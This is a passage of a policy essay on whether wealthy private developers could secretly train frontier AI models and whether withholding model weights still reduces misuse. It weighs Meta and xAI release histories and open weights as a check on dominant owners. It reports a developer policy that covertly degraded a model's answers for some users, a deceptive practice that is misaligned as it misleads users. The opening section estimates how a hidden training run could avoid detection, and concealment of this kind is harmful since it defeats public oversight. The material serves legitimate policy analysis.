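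A run just over the legal threshold is much smaller. At Grok 4's efficiency, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 49 million chip-hours, which would cost $98 million at $2 an hour. The laboratory could rent 20,000 H100 chips for 102 days. Epoch AI's electricity estimate for Grok 4 implies about 1.26 kilowatts per chip, so the run would draw roughly 25 megawatts, less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 1. Newer chips would reduce the number needed. A large commercial data centre could host the run without new construction.

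Satellite photographs would help little, because a building that trains a secret model looks much like one that serves a chatbot. The cloud company would know that somebody had rented 20,000 chips, but the customer could truthfully call itself an AI start-up. Outsiders might therefore know that the laboratory existed but not how capable its model was or what the owner wanted it for.

People are more likely than equipment to reveal the project. If each of 150 employees had an independent 1% chance of telling a journalist or an official in a given year, the chance that at least one would tell is 78%. With a 0.1% chance each, it falls to 14%. High pay and secrecy agreements would lower the risk of a leak, while a belief that the owner was doing something dangerous would raise it. In California and Illinois, a secrecy agreement can't lawfully stop safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger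 to the authorities. But if the owner told each team only what it needed to know, most of the staff might not learn of anything alarming to report.

The project would be easier to hide once training ended. The owner could return most of the rented chips, dismiss many of the engineers and run the model on far fewer machines. Suppliers and regulators would have their best chance of noticing the project during the months of training, but no American law requires a laboratory without revenue to tell them what it is doing during that time.

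## Whether rich private developers make restrictions on weights pointless

If a billionaire can train a frontier model almost unsupervised, it may seem pointless for other developers to keep their weights private. The futility argument has four steps:

1. Some private owners can train a model equal to any that other developers withhold.
2. Withholding weights therefore does not keep the capability away from dangerous people.
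3. Withholding has costs, because researchers, small firms and the public lose the use of the weights.
4. Restricting weights therefore brings costs without safety.

Step 1 is roughly true, though xAI's record suggests that the owner may be some months late. Step 3 is also true. The mistake is in step 2, because the fact that some dangerous people could get the capability anyway doesn't mean that all of them could. Restrictions on weights can still keep it from the rest.

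Mark Zuckerberg makes a related argument about countries in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated August 10, 2026. He writes that restricting what individuals can use leads to centralisation, and that society should be especially wary of such restrictions if other nations are less strict. This argument is stronger than the one about billionaires, because a foreign company that publishes its weights makes them available to everyone, while a billionaire who trains a private model and keeps it does not.

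### Eight thousand people and almost none

If one person in a million wants to cause mass harm, about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people do. Among the roughly 700 people who could pay for a final training run like Grok 4's, the expected number is 0.0007.

The figure of 8,000 is too high for potential misusers of a published model, because most people lack the equipment or skill to run a large one. If ten million people could run one, about ten of them would be malicious, using the one-in-a-million guess. Ten million is still about 14,000 times as many as 700, and the number of malicious people would differ by the same ratio whatever the true rate of malice, as long as it is equal in both groups.

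Counting people doesn't account for how much harm each of them could do. An owner with 150 engineers and a private laboratory is more likely to succeed than an amateur with the same model. But the two groups would be equally dangerous only if the owner were 14,000 times as likely to succeed. That is possible while amateurs have almost no chance, but a sufficiently helpful model would raise their chances too much for that ratio to hold. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Dario Amodei's worry that unskilled people might benefit most from AI that could guide them through making a biological weapon. A billionaire could already hire virologists, although they might refuse or tell others about the plan.

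Restrictions on weights can't stop the 700 people who could train their own model from misusing it, but that is a poor reason to give up on stopping ten million others.

The protection is also temporary. If the cost of matching Grok 4 fell tenfold every two years, it would reach $49,000 in eight years, and a small criminal group could then train its own model. Withholding weights probably delays such a group by much less than eight years, since somebody else is likely to publish an equally capable model sooner.

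### What one more release adds

For misuse by any group, the marginal risk of a release is roughly

number of malicious people × (chance of success with the weights − chance of success without them).

Suppose that each of the ten malicious downloaders has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster with what is available now, and that a new release raises this to 1 in 1,000. The release then adds 0.009 expected disasters a year. Suppose also that a malicious owner has a 50% chance of success with a privately trained model, and 51% if they also have another company's released weights. If the expected number of such owners is 0.0007, the release adds 0.000007. Almost all of the risk the release adds comes from the downloaders, although a malicious owner is far more dangerous than any one of them.

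These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on what is already public. If an equally capable open-weight model exists, the downloaders already have a 1 in 1,000 chance, and the new release adds nothing. If such a model will appear in three months anyway, withholding this one prevents about 0.002 expected disasters. Other people's published weights therefore weaken the case for withholding much more than private wealth does.

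Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, updated that May, scored higher on general benchmarks, and anyone could download it. Those benchmarks did not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous. If it was equally dangerous, keeping the weights of Opus 4 private did little to stop people who could run R1. DeepSeek's founder controls the company, but this mattered here only because DeepSeek published the model.

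Meta has built a similar comparison into its safety rules. Its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The replacement, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, uses whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one. Read literally, the old wording would let a dangerous model pass as soon as another developer offered an equivalent, while under the new wording Meta could still count the model's contribution.

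Many small increases in risk can add up. If ten companies each publish a slightly better model, and each release adds 0.0009 expected disasters a year, together they add the same 0.009 as the single large release. Yet every company can truthfully describe its contribution as small, and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

### When the owner publishes

When a rich developer publishes a model's weights, millions of people can use a capability that only a few could afford to develop. xAI and Meta have both done this, mostly with models that were no longer the best available.

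| Model | Launched | Weights published | Position when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | 2024 | xAI had not yet reached the frontier |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | At launch | Meta's most advanced model, but weaker than expected |
| Grok 2.5 | 2024 | August 2025 | xAI already had Grok 3 and Grok 4 |
| Muse Glimmer | August 10, 2026 | At launch | Much smaller than rivals' leading models |
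| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5, 2026 | October 15, 2026 | Meta already had Muse Spark 1.3 |

When xAI published Grok 2.5, Musk called it the company's "best model last year", according to Jiang in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. xAI had reached the frontier with Grok 3 in February 2025, so Grok 2.5 was at least six months behind when it was released. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* reports that Chinese models such as Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 already led among open-weight models. Releasing Grok 2.5 therefore probably added little risk. The licence's ban on commercial use might stop competitors, but it would not prevent criminals from misusing the model.

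Musk promised that Grok 3's weights would follow in about six months. TechBriefly (2026) reported that when an X user asked in February 2026 whether xAI would publish them, he answered "Yes". According to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, they were still not public about a year after the promise, but this source only summarizes a Reddit discussion. Even if xAI had kept to the schedule, Grok 3 would have been a year old when its weights were released.

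Meta has changed course twice. It launched its open-weight Llama family in February 2023, and in a 2024 post Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it would stop a few companies from holding all the power (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Muse Spark, launched in April 2026, was Meta's first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*.

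Four months later Meta began publishing model weights again. It released Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). In early September Meta had not decided whether to publish the stronger Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Meta therefore now publishes some models and keeps others closed.

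Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 about ten weeks after the model's launch. If the model already trailed the leaders in August, as later headlines about Meta "edging closer" suggest, it was more than ten weeks behind them when the weights came out. The title of Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) compares the model only with other American models. Moonshot AI, which also publishes weights, may already have offered a better one; its Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored even Meta's Muse Wonder.

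Still, people can now run a very large model cheaply. Meta's published version, Muse Spark Open, has 816 billion weights, uses 42 billion of them at a time, and fits on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Running it for one person therefore costs a tiny fraction of what training it did, though fine-tuning needs more equipment.

Meta gave the model extra safety training before publishing it and says the model met the company's thresholds for release. Its announcement also recommends software for training the model further, which is useful to honest developers but also to anyone who wants to remove the safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) had earlier found the risks of the original Muse Spark acceptable "for release in Meta AI", the company's own assistant. That judgment relied partly on safeguards around the hosted model, which a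 downloaded copy doesn't have.

Zuckerberg now says that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. In his August essay, he announces that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This partly addresses the complaint in the *AI Safety Index* that Meta's board had no power over releases. Zuckerberg still has enough votes to replace the directors, but overruling them would now be harder to hide.

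### Open weights as a check on owners

Rich private developers can also be a reason to publish more weights. If a few owners have the only frontier models, everyone else needs their permission to use one and has no comparable model for competing with or resisting them. Zuckerberg argues that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. The LessWrong post mainly warns about open models, but it also calls them one of the few checks on "a small circle of billionaires and tech elites".

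Konwinski gives an example from mid-2026. Anthropic had adopted a policy that could worsen its product's answers, without telling the user, when someone seemed to be training a competing AI system. It reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make. Nobody can secretly degrade a model that a user has downloaded. But the complaints worked, so outsiders had some influence over a closed developer even without its weights.

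Published weights could restrain owners. Customers who dislike one company's terms can run another company's published model on their own machines. Researchers can look inside a model for the hidden loyalties that Forethought warns about, if the developer publishes the same version it uses. Hospitals, courts and opposition parties can have capable AI that no rival can switch off.

An owner who wants to dominate has no reason to publish the best model, so any check on that owner has to come from weights that someone else publishes, which are often older. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task, though they say the gap had recently narrowed. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", and Meta waited longer than that to publish Muse Spark 1.2. By his measure, the leader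 would have had plenty of time to use its advantage.

A downloaded model also doesn't give its user the means to train a successor. This may be why Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and calls for a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale compute, the best available models and technical staff. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. Konwinski accepts that even a well-funded commons would have less money than the largest private laboratories, but hopes that scarcity would lead its researchers to methods those laboratories overlook.

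Some critics reject the choice between a few owners having the weights and everybody having them. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly lists other ways to restrain AI companies, including independent audits, liability for harm, public research funding and rules for high-risk uses. Auditors can examine a private model without releasing its weights to the public. But audits need a law that covers the owner, and current American law largely exempts a laboratory without revenue.

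### Who gains most from a published model

Publishing weights gives everyone the same model but not the same compute. Zuckerberg finds this reassuring, because police and armies have more compute than criminals and can "generate significantly more intelligence from the same models". Wealth brings the same advantage. A company with 300,000 chips can run a vast number of copies at once, while somebody with two desktop computers can run one. Publishing weights might therefore strengthen the already powerful most.

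This objection is weak when applied to the model's developer, which could already run as many copies as it could afford. Publishing the model gives the developer little extra capability and ends its exclusive use. The objection is much stronger for everyone else, because rival companies and governments would gain more than individuals. Publishing may therefore mostly move power from one large organisation to several others, which is still an improvement if the danger is a single owner with no equal.

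The advantage of extra compute also varies by task. Zuckerberg compares a society in which only one person has a superintelligent lawyer with one in which everybody does. In the second, a rich litigant could still pay for the AI lawyer to spend longer on a case, but that would probably matter less than having the only one. In hacking, a thousand copies of a model can search far more software for flaws than one can, so a large compute advantage remains important after the weights are published.

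Zuckerberg also describes a case in which published weights would not be enough. An AI that improves itself might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of computing. Suppose its owner has a fraction f of the world's compute. The owner's AI would outweigh everyone else's combined if

100f > 1 − f,

which is true when f is more than 1/101, or about 1%. Giving the public last season's model would barely change this. Zuckerberg's answer is that companies must build so much compute that most of it can serve people's own goals while the rest keeps up with self-improving rivals. That depends on the companies' restraint, including Meta's, and not on open weights.

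The owners of stronger models might protect everyone from people who misuse weaker ones. In an exchange quoted in the LessWrong post, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, suggests that a minor laboratory might publish a dangerous model about a year after the leaders had one. He expects that much more capable AI would by then probably detect terrorists who used that model, and could limit the damage if an attack went ahead, though he says he isn't confident of this. The post objects that such protection would require worldwide surveillance, which no country could realistically impose alone, and that AI help with biological weapons is arriving before the defences.

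Kokotajlo's argument is a problem for anyone who hopes that open weights will restrain the leaders. If the leaders' AI is so far ahead that they can easily neutralise anyone with a published model, the public can't use that model to resist them. A gap small enough for the public to resist would also leave the leaders less able to stop the model's misuse. The benefit and the risk needn't be equal, though, because a model might help citizens detect fraud without helping anyone make a pathogen.

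Defence is especially uncertain in biology. Zuckerberg points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He suggests changing strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. Meta could respond to an attack by withholding its next model, but people would still have copies of the one that made the attack possible.

### Misuse by many and domination by a few

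Someone who mainly fears misuse by large numbers of people still has good reason to withhold the weights of a newly dangerous model until an equally capable one is public. Billionaires affect this reasoning mainly when they publish their models, so rules on publication should apply to xAI and Meta as strictly as to anyone else. Özcan and colleagues propose opening models in tiers, based on evidence that developers have reduced the risks. The EU already does this in part, because its exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk, as Constantin notes.

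Such rules would need international support. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2026. If Chinese companies publish models as capable as those American companies withhold, the American restrictions will delay access to such models only briefly. The restrictions may still be worthwhile for any model well ahead of those people can download.

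Restrictions on weights are likely to do almost nothing for someone who mainly fears domination by a few owners. They don't stop an owner from training a private model, and they may leave everyone else with weaker tools. Publishing more models would help somewhat, but inspections, competition and shared access to compute deal more directly with an owner who publishes nothing.

People who fear both dangers can treat models differently according to what they can do. They could support publishing a model that helps people write software or check contracts, while opposing the release of one that makes biological weapons much easier to build. Inspectors and vetted researchers could have access to the dangerous model without the public getting a copy. Zuckerberg suggests that laboratories give the government partly trained versions of new models, along with technical staff, so that it can repair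 vulnerable systems before the models are released. If the law required this of private laboratories too, officials would learn what an owner was building months before it was finished. But they would also get early use of the most powerful AI, which is dangerous if the person seeking control is a head of state.
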